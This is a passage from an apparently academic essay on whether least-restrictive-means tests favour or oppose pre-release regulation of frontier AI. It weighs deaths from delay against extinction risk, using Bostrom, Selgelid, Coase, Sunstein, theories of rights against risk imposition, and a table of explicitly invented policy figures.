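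Kulveit also predicted that people would cite the paper as a general case for acceleration, regardless of its qualifications. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarized the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading presented a conditional argument about existing people's interests as a recommendation, though the summary added that a pause might make sense near the end of development.

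Even those interests conflict. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while healthy young people have time to wait for a safer one. He argues that the best date is earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off. This is probably the most sympathetic part of the case for speed, since it puts dying patients' interests ahead of those of comfortable people with decades left. However, it assumes that poor people would get the treatments, and the model assigns everyone the full gain in life expectancy.

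The result of a least-infringement test would also depend on whether people could get the same medical benefits at less risk. Several commenters suggested medical research that uses narrower AI systems, or none. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence if people became confident that ageing-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without it. He says progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but he gives no probability for a breakthrough. Without that probability, it is hard to say how many deaths during a delay only superintelligence could have prevented.

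### The trans-fat dispute

Public-health ethicists had already argued about whether a least-restrictive test should count the harm caused by delay. In 2010 David Resnik criticised the bans that several parts of the United States and Puerto Rico had placed on trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. According to Allen and Selgelid, he ranked the options from least to most restrictive: education, mandatory labelling, taxes, food quality standards and bans. He argued that bans might fail the test because education and labelling together might work just as well. He accepted that nobody yet knew whether they would, and concluded that governments should wait for better evidence before imposing bans.

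James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that people would very probably die while governments waited to find out. They said Resnik had given no reason to think that these deaths mattered less than the loss of freedom to buy or sell trans fats. On their reading, a policy fails the necessity condition if another policy offers a better balance of moral benefits over moral costs, and lives lost to waiting count among those costs.

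They also accused Resnik of counting liberty twice, once when weighing a ban's benefits against its costs and again when looking for the least restrictive option. Allen and Selgelid reject this charge because the conditions are separate requirements, and a policy gets no extra credit for meeting more of them. They compare the conditions to a plant's need for enough water but not too much. Both requirements mention water, but that does not give water too much importance.

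Allen and Selgelid do not side entirely with either party on the deaths. They class the deaths that worried Wilson and Dawson as forgone benefits, which the test does not count. But Resnik could use the test to reject a ban only with evidence that education and labelling would work as well.

In that dispute, Resnik wanted to wait before restricting a product, and his critics argued for regulation by pointing to the people who would die in the meantime. Opponents of AI regulation now make the same kind of argument about people who would die before a product is approved. Anyone who accepts the argument against delaying approval should also accept it against delaying restrictions. If a developer's model is already helping criminals to attack hospitals, waiting for proof that liability law has failed also leads to deaths.

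### Whether delay belongs in the test

The trans-fat classification does not fit AI neatly. Allen and Selgelid could class the heart-disease deaths as foregone benefits because the government had not yet banned trans fats. A pre-release examination is a government intervention that delays the treatment, so the patients' deaths could count as infringement costs of the examination.

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that a pause in AI development would probably cause "grave harm" to billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another replied that delayed medical progress was a forgone benefit rather than a grave harm.

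Regulation that delays a benefit can either fail to help people or actively stop help from reaching them. A doctor who stays at home fails to help a patient, whereas an official who closes the road to an ambulance stops help from arriving. If a hospital has an AI system that reliably detects a fatal condition and the state orders it to switch the system off, the state resembles the official. The patients would otherwise have received help, so their loss could reasonably count as I(x). A cure that a future model might help someone discover is much more like help that nobody has yet sent. The ambulance comparison also leaves out risks to other people, which can give the official a reason to close the road, for example if it crosses a bridge that may collapse onto the houses below.

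Delay could also enter the test if a legislature defined the benefit that every option must provide as treatment for patients by a certain date. An examination that missed the date would not qualify, even if it infringed nothing. But the legislature would presumably also set a safety target, which an immediate release might miss. If no option meets both targets, the test cannot be used to choose among the options, and someone has to decide how much delay to accept for how much safety.

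Most delay arguments are therefore about proportionality, but they still matter. Allen and Selgelid say that when officials put off a useful measure because the evidence is uncertain, they arguably owe a justification for the benefits people lose. The same should apply to officials who put off a useful technology. But an opponent of the examination then has to estimate how many people the delay would harm and compare that with the harm the examination would prevent, rather than only point to a faster option.

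### Can people recover from a delay?

One reason to treat the two losses differently is that humanity can recover from delaying a technology but not from an extinction it causes. A society that waits ten years and then finds that the technology was safe can still use it. Waiting also gives people time to learn whether it is safe.

The obvious reply is that people who die during those ten years do not recover. A woman who dies of cancer in the third year will never benefit from the cure, even if humanity eventually gets it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats delay as just an inconvenience. But it shows that each death is irreversible, not that delay is as bad as extinction. Extinction would kill the same woman along with everyone else, and no one would be left to benefit later.

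Whether a delay harms people on balance also depends on the number of lives lost and the risk avoided. If an examination delayed by six months a technology that would end all death, about 31 million people, or 0.4% of everyone alive, would die in the meantime. That assumption is very generous to the case for speed, but the examination would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Releasing an ordinary frontier model six months earlier would save only a small fraction of those 31 million people, but the model probably also carries a much smaller risk of extinction.

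Another commenter on Bostrom's paper compared two hypothetical launches to isolate what is special about extinction. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The second is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest very long lives. Life expectancy is the same in both, but in the second the survivors can have children and rebuild. Most people would still find the second launch monstrous, and the commenter concluded that they should reject the first as well.

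Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are identical. He also noted that the second deal leaves people with very unequal lifespans. His first answer is a problem for the case for speed, because if killing people is worse than letting events take their course, then deaths from a dangerous launch may also be worse than deaths from old age during a delay. The surgery analogy treats the two kinds of death alike, because a patient who wants to live has little reason to care which one kills him.

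Humanity cannot always recover from delay either. Bostrom worries that a pause could become a permanent ban, or that a war or engineered pandemic could ruin civilisation before anyone builds the technology that might have prevented it. In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed this background danger against the danger of launching AGI. He found that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Irreversibility therefore justifies demanding a much lower risk than a person concerned only with their own lifespan would demand, and it strengthens the case for pauses with a clear end, but it does not justify waiting for ever.

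### Selgelid's hypothetical pathogen

A numerical example from gain-of-function research shows how much the rule for comparing such outcomes matters. In this research, scientists make viruses or bacteria more transmissible or more dangerous, usually to prepare for natural pandemics. An altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory, or someone could use the research to build a weapon. In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and the National Institutes of Health commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016).

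In Selgelid's hypothetical case, refraining from the research results in 10,000,000 expected deaths and proceeding results in 9,660,000. Expected deaths are the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. By that measure, scientists should proceed, because doing so saves 340,000 lives on average. But the worst outcome is 100 million deaths if they refrain and 2.5 billion if they proceed. Under a worst-case rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, they should refrain.

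A small error in the probabilities could reverse the expected-value conclusion here. Since proceeding would cause 9,660,000 expected deaths in total, the outcome with 2.5 billion deaths can have a probability of at most about 0.4%. If scientists' estimate of that probability is too low by only about 1 in 7,000, the extra expected deaths cancel the advantage of proceeding. Nobody can estimate the chance of a laboratory pandemic that precisely, and estimates of AI catastrophe are surely less precise. The worst-case rule avoids this problem by ignoring probabilities, but it would give the same answer if the larger disaster were a million times less likely. In that case, refraining would sacrifice many lives to avoid something that would almost certainly never happen.

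Selgelid adopts neither rule as a complete guide. His framework rates research along several dimensions, including how confident people can be that less risky research would not be equally beneficial. This is close to a least-infringement test, with risk in place of infringement. He also holds that policy should, as far as possible, reflect the public's values and willingness to take risks. On that view, scientists should not decide alone whether a 3.4% lower expected death toll is worth the chance of a disaster 25 times as large.

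## The view that developers infringe the public's rights by imposing risk

A scientist who makes a virus more transmissible endangers people who have never heard of the experiment. Selgelid counts "freedom from significant risks in the absence of consent" as a form of individual liberty, and suggests that exposing people to danger without asking them may be wrong in much the same way as quarantining them. Advocates of restraint can make the same argument about frontier AI developers. If people have a claim against being exposed to risks they haven't agreed to bear, a law that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model protects liberty. The company then has to justify the release, whereas Montana's act puts the burden of proof on the state.

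### A less risky route to the same benefit

Selgelid prefers safer research when it is equally beneficial. Applied to AI, this means a developer may impose a risk only if no less risky option yields comparable benefits. In the formula, X is the set of ways the developer could build and release a model, E(x) is the benefits, and I(x) is the risk to other people. For example, a company could not justify letting anyone download a model if it could help patients just as much by giving the model only to hospitals.

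Medical ethics already has a similar rule. Selgelid reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his co-authors took it from the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report, which cover experiments on human subjects. They argued that it should also protect people outside the laboratory who might catch an altered virus. Lipsitch wanted reviewers to compare a dangerous study with safer ones and check that any extra risk brings enough extra benefit. On this approach, a developer could not defend a risky new model by listing what it can do, because an older model may already do most of it. That comparison is a judgment of proportionality and goes beyond the least-infringement test.

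### Can a risk infringe a right if nobody gets hurt?

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour, the gun does not fire, and the neighbour never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, uses this case to show that a risk can violate someone's rights without harming them. Judith Jarvis Thomson called this "pure" risk imposition in her essay "Imposing Risks". The man's enjoyment could never justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and the state could punish him afterwards. If critics are right to compare AI development to Russian roulette, a developer whose model has never hurt anyone may still have wronged the people it endangered.

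Philosophers give several explanations of why imposing risk is wrong. Finkelstein, in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that exposure to a risk is itself a harm, even after it is clear that nothing worse will happen. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends a separate right that others not impose risks of harm on us. Other writers hold that a risk diminishes a person's autonomy, and this explanation fits a least-restrictive test best. If someone buries a landmine in a field, people who live nearby can no longer walk across it safely, even if nobody ever steps on the mine.

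A family can move away from a chemical plant, at some cost, but nobody can move away from the risk that AI causes human extinction. Inserra's point that a law is harder to escape than a product therefore counts against developers when the risk is this serious. Releasing a model that might kill everyone is more like imposing a law, because people who refuse to use the model still face the danger.

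Libertarians cannot easily dismiss this argument, because a belief in strong rights over one's body and property also supports a claim against being endangered. McCarthy notes that Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, admitted there that risk creates "serious" problems for theories of natural rights.

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, gives grounds for rejecting two excuses a developer might offer, that it meant no harm and that a criminal misused its model. In one of her examples, a man flips his light switch as he does every evening and, through a freak series of coincidences, badly burns his neighbour. She thinks he infringed the neighbour's claim not to be harmed, although he was not at fault. She also thinks that a person can cause harm through someone else's voluntary act. Selgelid reports that the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke similarly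 holds scientists morally responsible for harm that they both foresee and enable. A developer that expects some customers to use its model for cyberattacks likewise foresees and enables harm.

However, Thomson's claim is a claim against being harmed, and McCarthy notes that she argued against a general right not to be put at risk. Her view therefore supports a victim's complaint after a disaster better than a complaint about a release that hurts nobody. It also gives a developer little guidance in advance, because what the man with the light switch ought to do depends on facts he cannot know.

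John Oberdiek, who wrote *Imposing Risk*, judges risks by the available evidence instead. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he relies on the law's idea of a reasonable person, who must investigate the relevant facts with reasonable care before acting. This standard is more useful for AI because a company that skipped the obvious tests could not excuse itself by saying it had no evidence of danger.

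### A state's duty to prevent catastrophe

If people have a claim against such risks, governments may have a duty to enforce it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life, which they think requires states to act against threats to life, and on the precautionary principle. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. They say that most experts who warn of extinction consider its probability unclear and therefore refuse to rule it out, and they do not themselves claim that it is likely.

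If Druzin and colleagues are right, a government that left developers alone would be breaking international law. The claim is ambitious, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precise content of the precautionary principle. The claim also leaves open what a government should do, since several laws might reduce the risk enough, and a least-restrictive test could still help a government choose among them.

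In its strongest form, the precautionary principle forbids any action that might be seriously dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, as Selgelid explains, objected that this rule contradicts itself. Genetically modified crops might damage the environment, but doing without them might lead to a famine, so the rule forbids both growing them and not growing them. Sunstein instead proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, under which governments should avoid courses of action that could be catastrophic, provided that the catastrophe is more than a remote possibility. Extinction is clearly catastrophic, so in the case of AI the dispute would be about how likely it is.

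The principle does not specify how likely a catastrophe must be, and Selgelid notes that more cautious people will set the threshold lower. It can also forbid every option when all of them are dangerous enough. Suppose a government thinks that AI might kill everyone, but also that a pandemic might do so without AI's help. The principle then forbids both building AI and not building it. A claim against risk imposition could favor not building it, because the developer would impose the first danger but only fail to prevent the second. This assumes that causing a danger is worse than failing to prevent one, which depends on the choice of baseline.

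### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause various levels of harm in the five years to late 2030. The survey ran for three rounds using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The highest level of harm, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions, such as a global collapse of democracy.

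In a business-as-usual scenario, where companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. In a second scenario with "pragmatic" safeguards, the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

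The experts thought that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to these risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing them to governance bodies and companies that develop general-purpose AI. This supports the complaint that one group creates the danger and another bears it. The second scenario also suggests that less risky options exist. But the test requires an option with comparable benefits, and a survey about harm cannot establish how much the safeguards would reduce the benefits.

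Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They add that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below 10%. The threshold for catastrophe is also far below extinction. A loss of $100 billion is about $12 per person alive, and a million people die of all causes roughly every six days.

Nobody can combine the 24 figures into a single risk either, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by late 2030 would be 85%, but overlapping categories are not independent. The figures also describe AI as a whole, so they do not measure how much danger a particular company's next model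 would add.

Someone still has to make that estimate, and the developer is a poor choice. In the dispute over altered flu viruses, Lipsitch and a colleague used data on past laboratory infections to estimate a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic for each year a laboratory operates. Ron Fouchier, who had made a bird flu virus that spread between ferrets, started from the same data but allowed for his own laboratory's precautions. According to Selgelid, he calculated that such research would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier may have known his laboratory best, but he had the most to lose from a high estimate.

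### Would a right against risk forbid driving?

Almost everything people do puts someone else at risk. Driving can kill a pedestrian, and Smith points out that even making toast creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour. A strict right against risk would seem to forbid both. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* calls this the "Paralysis Problem". If the right is too strict to take seriously, an advocate of restraint cannot use it against developers.

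McCarthy replies that people may sometimes infringe a right. If you suddenly need a drug to survive and your neighbour, who has plenty, is away on holiday, you may take some. The good that results has to outweigh the burden on the person whose right you infringe. For a risk, McCarthy measures that burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. A pleasant drive in the country is therefore worth the small risk to people who live near the road. Speeding normally isn't worth the risk, but it may be if a passenger is critically injured. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so dangerous that in normal circumstances no benefit could justify it.

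Smith objects that McCarthy's reply weakens rights, because a right that gives way to someone's wish for toast can't matter much. The reply also creates a problem for advocates of AI restraint. If a large enough benefit can justify a risk, developers can cite the centuries of extra life in Bostrom's model. Advocates would have to argue that even a small chance of extinction is, like the radiation, a burden that no benefit can outweigh.

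### Thresholds and normal outcomes

Another way to justify allowing driving is to say that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Suppose the right covers any chance of death greater than 1 in 500,000. The risk from making toast is well below this limit, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction exposes every person alive to 50 times the limit. The threshold reply therefore still works when applied to extinction risk, and under it developers would have to show that the risk is extremely small.

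Smith describes two cases that a threshold gets wrong. In the first, a man picks one of 100,000 revolvers at random, points it at his neighbour and pulls the trigger. Only one revolver has a bullet, in one of its six chambers, so the risk is 1 in 600,000. That is below the threshold, but the man still wrongs his neighbour.

In the second case, a man can dump toxic waste in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, which gives each of a million people downstream a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, only dumping in the pond infringes a right, even though dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

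Extinction differs from the river case because everyone would die together, so each person's risk equals the risk of the whole disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is below everyone's threshold, yet it amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. Small risks also add up. If companies released a hundred models that each carried that risk, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000, even though no single release exceeded the threshold.

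Smith reports and rejects Nozick's alternative suggestion that driving differs from Russian roulette because driving has social value and is a normal part of life. Roulette would hardly become acceptable if a town made it a tradition. For the same reason, a developer cannot justify a risk by pointing out that its competitors impose it too.

Smith's solution is to also measure risk by how much explanation the harm would need. If a toaster started a fatal fire, people would ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak. If one of the 100,000 revolvers fired, nobody would need a special explanation, because the bullet had to be in one of them. He proposes that people have a right against actions for which harm would be a fairly normal outcome.

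This distinction could be useful for AI. If a developer understands why its model will not help anyone build a weapon, and several well-tested safeguards would have to fail before the model could do so, a disaster would need a special explanation, like the kitchen fire. If the developer has merely never seen the model misbehave and cannot explain why it behaves safely, the release looks more like the revolver. An outside examiner could ask which description is accurate without first agreeing on a probability. The question applies to extinction as well as to smaller harms. But probability still matters, as Smith accepts, because a disaster that requires several unusual failures may still be too likely.

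### Fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defends driving as part of a fair exchange. As Selgelid quotes him, everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden only when the exposure is part of "an equitable system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed. Driving fits this description because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from roads.

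Frontier AI fits this description less well. Developers share the danger, since they would die in an extinction too. But a farmer who never uses AI does not endanger anyone with it, has no say in what the companies build, and owns none of their shares. Defenders can reply that she would benefit from new medicines and cheaper goods. She may, but Hansson's rule requires an advantage for each person at risk, and Bostrom's model shows only that average life expectancy rises. A healthy young person who would do better by waiting for a safer launch could still object.

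Selgelid finds Hansson's rule too strict, because some inequality is unavoidable and a very large benefit may justify a little unfairness. He would treat a risk as more acceptable in a more equitable system. On this view, a developer could strengthen its case by sharing the gains widely.

Extinction is a harder problem for this reply, because a fair exchange usually works over time. Selgelid describes two bets on the roll of a die. The first pays $7 on a six and costs $1 on anything else, so a player gains about 33 cents per roll on average and should be willing to play repeatedly. The second pays $20,001 on five of the faces and costs $100,000 on the sixth. Its average return is higher, at about 83 cents, but almost anyone who is not very rich would refuse it, because they could lose their house on one bad roll. Driving is more like the first bet, since people collect the benefits of thousands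 of trips. Extinction is like losing the second bet with no chance to roll again, so no later benefit could make up for it. The exchange could still be fair if everyone's prospects were good enough beforehand.

### Compensation when nobody is left

Compensation works for many ordinary risks. The person who took the drug in McCarthy's example owes the neighbour for it, and a driver who injures someone normally has to pay damages. Holm's article discusses the idea that people may infringe one another's rights but then owe compensation, as another way out of the Paralysis Problem. Liability law could provide compensation for many harms from AI, such as money lost to fraud.

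Opponents of the pre-release examination propose liability as a less restrictive alternative. Liability might be as effective as an examination against fraud, but it can't be expected to add much protection against extinction. The threat of a lawsuit can't deter a developer from causing a disaster that would leave nobody to sue, pay damages or hear the case. Developers would still want to avoid dying, but they have that incentive without any law.

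A developer could instead compensate people in advance. Suppose everyone would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the price rises in proportion to the risk, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would cost $1,000 per person, or about $8 trillion in total. Even that sum would leave out future generations. Compensation also isn't consent. A man who plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour wrongs him even if he leaves him $1,000, because the neighbour never agreed to the risk.

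### Who could consent?

Asking everyone for consent would be impossible, and if each person had a veto, one refusal would stop a project that everyone else wanted. Selgelid therefore suggests seeking community consent through public deliberation. He also wants governments to consult other countries, since a pandemic would cross borders. In the debate over altered viruses, the microbiologist David Relman called it unethical to endanger so many members of the public "and then consult only scientists". An AI company that consults only its own staff and investors is open to the same criticism.

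A public body could organise the consultation. In the United States, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held public reviews of especially difficult human gene-transfer experiments. Selgelid thinks a similar body could help with research on altered viruses, though he warns that public review might spread dangerous information. A public AI review would face the same problem if it detailed how a model could help someone build a weapon.

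Community consent is weaker than individual consent because people who lose the vote still bear the risk, and one country's voters cannot consent for foreigners or later generations. Nor does community consent necessarily favour caution. Even if Haggstrom is right that ordinary people would refuse the gamble in Bostrom's model, a properly informed public might accept some smaller risk for the sake of medical progress. An advocate of restraint who relies on consent would then have a much weaker case against a developer who kept the risk to that level.

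## The view that the test favours neither side by itself

The case against regulation and the case against risky releases both start by assuming that one party must justify its conduct and that the other is harmed by it. On a third view, this assumption settles most of the dispute. Whichever party the law protects, the other loses something, so a test that counts only one party's losses will favour that party before anyone has compared the options.

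### Coase's rancher and farmer

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic version of this argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that when a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours harms the factory's owner. Economists of his time usually asked how to restrain the factory, but Coase thought they should ask which harm is more serious.

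His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops. One steer destroys a ton a year, two destroy 3 tons, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10. The crops sell for $1 a ton. If some cattle will always stray, people can have more meat only by accepting fewer crops.

Suppose the rancher has two steers and is thinking about buying a third, which would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes him pay for the damage, he will buy the steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to buy it, and he gives up that money if he goes ahead. Under either law, he buys a steer that would earn $4 and doesn't buy one that would earn $2. The law determines which of them pays the other, but the herd is the same size.

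Coase discusses a court case in which a man rebuilt his house with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, which blocked the flow of air and made his neighbour's chimneys smoke. A jury awarded the neighbour damages, but the appeal judges reversed the award, and one of them said that the neighbour had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires. Coase replied that both men caused it, since the smoke required both the wall and the fires. The neighbour looks like the only cause if one takes the wall for granted, as the judges did when they decided that its owner had a right to build it. Similarly, someone who takes a developer's right to release a model for granted will see a pre-release examination as the source of harm, while someone who takes the public's safety for granted will blame the release.

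Coase's argument also adds to the list of options, because the victim can sometimes avoid the harm for less than it would cost the injurer to prevent it. He imagines smoke that does $100 of damage a year. The factory could stop it with a device that costs $90, but the residents could avoid it for $40 by moving or taking precautions. A $100 tax on the factory would lead the owner to install the device, which costs $50 more than the residents' solution. A legislature that considers only restrictions on AI developers could make the same mistake if hospitals could protect their computers from attack for less than the restrictions would cost. It is hard to think of a similar precaution the public could take against extinction.

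Coase's result that the law does not affect the size of the herd depends on bargaining being free. He accepts that the law does determine the outcome when a bargain would cost more than it gains. A rancher can negotiate with one neighbour, but an AI developer would have to negotiate with billions of people and with future generations. Which party the law protects therefore matters a great deal for frontier AI.

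Reciprocity also does not make the two parties' claims equal. In Smith's roulette case, the neighbour would be in no danger if he slept somewhere else, and stopping the gunman deprives him of something he enjoys, but nobody thinks this makes the gunman's claim as strong as the neighbour's. Coase shows that protecting one party harms the other, but some harms deserve little weight or none. He mostly compares the market value of what people produce, though he says a real choice between policies should consider effects on every part of life. He also endorses the economist Frank Knight's view that such problems ultimately become "a study of aesthetics and morals".

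### Sunstein on precaution

Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) relies on a similar symmetry between risks. He accepts weak versions of the principle, which say that governments need not wait for certainty before they act, just as people buckle their seatbelts without expecting to crash. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. This version does require the risk to be scientifically plausible, but that is a low bar.

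The strong version forbids both regulating and doing nothing, since regulation can also endanger people, often by depriving them of a benefit. If a government requires long trials of new medicines, it protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them.

Regulation can also replace one danger with another. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most products that contain asbestos, but some of the substitutes also cause cancer. A later head of the agency worried about strict limits on arsenic in drinking water because, she said, the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and their customers had dug wells with even worse water. The strong principle forbids both leaving the arsenic in the water and setting the strict limit, because either might kill people.

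The principle would treat the pre-release examination the same way. An unexamined model might help someone attack a hospital, but the examination might delay a treatment or push the work towards less careful developers. Harm is plausible either way, so the principle forbids both requiring the examination and not requiring it.

Inserra's demand for clear proof of a risk before lawmakers act is close to a strong precautionary principle applied to regulation. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists issued in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Each position gives a lot of weight to one kind of mistake and fairly little to the other. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

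His argument does not show that the dangers on each side are equal. A government might have strong evidence that a model helps criminals and only a vague hope that it will help patients. An advocate of restraint can also avoid the contradiction by counting only the dangers that people create, not those they fail to prevent, but this requires a baseline for telling the two apart.

A least-restrictive test is less likely to lead to paralysis than the strong principle. The strong principle rules out any option that carries a serious risk, so it may rule out all of them. The test selects the best of the options that meet the target, so it produces an answer whenever at least one does. However, someone still has to choose what to minimise and what to guarantee.

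### An example with invented figures

Suppose a legislature considers five policies for frontier models. All the figures below are invented. The burden on developers runs from 0 to 100. The benefit is a percentage of the good the models would do without new rules, assuming no catastrophe.

| Policy | Burden on developers | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 5% | 100 |
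| Disclosure | 10 | 4% | 98 |
| Audit before release | 30 | 2% | 85 |
| Long halt | 90 | 0.5% | 40 |
| Badly designed licence | 50 | 4.5% | 80 |

Let B(x) be the burden of policy x, R(x) the chance of catastrophe and V(x) the benefit. An opponent of regulation can write the test as:

minimise B(x) subject to R(x) ≤ r

This is the usual formula with the developers' burden as the infringement and a cap on risk, r, as the target. An advocate of restraint can reverse it, so that risk becomes the infringement and the target is a minimum benefit, v:

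minimise R(x) subject to V(x) ≥ v

If the opponent caps the risk at 4%, disclosure, the audit and the long halt all qualify, and disclosure has the lowest burden. If the advocate requires a benefit of at least 80, every policy except the long halt qualifies, and the audit has the lowest risk. Each side can honestly say that its preferred policy passed a least-restrictive test.

It looks as though the disagreement comes entirely from what each side minimises. But changing the target can change the result just as much:

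| Policy selected | Minimising burden, if the cap on risk is | Minimising risk, if the required benefit is |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 5% or higher | Above 98, up to 100 |
| Disclosure | 4% to just under 5% | Above 85, up to 98 |
| Audit before release | 2% to just under 4% | Above 40, up to 85 |
| Long halt | 0.5% to just under 2% | 40 or lower |
| Badly designed licence | Never | Never |

Both versions of the test can therefore select anything from no new rules to a long halt. An opponent of regulation who accepted a 1% cap on risk would have to support the halt, even if they wanted to minimise the burden on developers, while an advocate of restraint would have to oppose even disclosure after promising to preserve 99% of the benefit. When someone calls their policy the least restrictive, it helps to ask what level of risk or benefit they have guaranteed.

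The two sides can also agree on both a maximum risk and a minimum benefit. If they cap the risk at 2% and require a benefit of at least 85, both versions select the audit, because no other policy meets both targets. If they raise the cap to 4%, disclosure also qualifies, and the sides disagree again because disclosure has the lower burden and the audit has the lower risk. But their dispute is now much smaller, since they only have to decide whether cutting the risk from 4% to 2% is worth 20 more units of burden and 13 fewer units of benefit.

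Neither version of the test can select the licence, whatever the targets are. Compared with disclosure, the licence puts five times the burden on developers, leaves a higher chance of catastrophe and delivers less benefit, so disclosure meets every target that the licence meets. Legislators can therefore reject a wasteful rule without first settling whether liberty matters more than safety. Bostrom's worry about rules that produce paperwork without safety applies to policies like the licence. But legislators have to agree on the figures, at least roughly. A supporter of the licence would probably say that it lowers the risk to 1%, and the test cannot correct that estimate.

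The test also leaves out any disadvantage that has no column in the table. Suppose the legislature adds a sixth policy, under which the state pays for better security at hospitals and power stations. This policy puts no burden on developers, reduces the risk to 4% and leaves the benefit at 100. With the cap at 4%, the opponent's version would select it over disclosure, even if it cost taxpayers billions.

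### Does counting every cost turn the test into balancing?

The natural remedy is to count everyone's losses, as Coase recommends when he tells policymakers to consider the total effect. But if the legislature adds up every loss, including forgone benefits, it no longer needs a target. It can choose the policy with the lowest total, which turns the least-restrictive test into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

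The invented figures show how this happens. Count each unit of burden as 1, each unit of lost benefit as 1, and each percentage point of catastrophe risk as w. The total cost of a policy is then:

T(x) = B(x) + (100 − V(x)) + w × R(x)

If w is below 12, having no new rules gives the lowest total. Disclosure is best when w is between 12 and 16.5, the audit between 16.5 and 70, and the long halt above 70. The licence is never best here either. The legislature has removed the targets, but the answer now depends on the weight it gives to catastrophe.

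This view will disappoint people who wanted the test to give liberty special protection. In the trans-fat dispute, Wilson and Dawson argued that once officials have found the policies with the best balance of benefits and costs, a preference for the least restrictive one can only break ties. Allen and Selgelid think that even using it to break ties would be arbitrary. If one policy infringes only liberty, another infringes only justice, and the two infringements are equally serious, they see no reason to favour liberty. On their account, the broader least-infringement test would not break this tie, because neither infringement is less serious.

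Balancing also removes the protection for safety. Suppose w is 20, so the audit has a total score of 85 and having no new rules scores 100, where lower is better. If researchers then discover that the models would do slightly more good without new rules, raising the benefit of that policy from 100 to 116, its score falls to 84 and balancing selects it despite the 5% chance of catastrophe. A firm 2% cap on that chance would still rule it out, however large the benefit became.

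Allen and Selgelid accept trade-offs of this kind. Their graded alternative to a pass-or-fail test lets a policy's strength in one respect make up for weakness in another, so a very effective quarantine could be acceptable despite a severe loss of liberty. Selgelid's framework for research on dangerous viruses allows the same kind of trade-off. A graded test avoids rejecting an excellent policy because it narrowly fails one condition. But it also lets many small benefits outweigh a serious wrong to a few people, the kind of result many people want rights to prevent.

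Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, also favours weighing costs against benefits. He argues that this can be the foundation of a principled approach, whereas precaution cannot help people make difficult choices in a non-arbitrary way.

### Special protection needs its own argument

Defenders of this third view can admit that balancing removes special protection, and reply that the test never justified that protection. The test requires people to choose the smallest infringement among the options that meet the target. It does not establish that restricting developers' freedom is the only infringement that counts, or that a cap on risk should hold however much good a model would do, so anyone who wants those rules has to argue for them separately.

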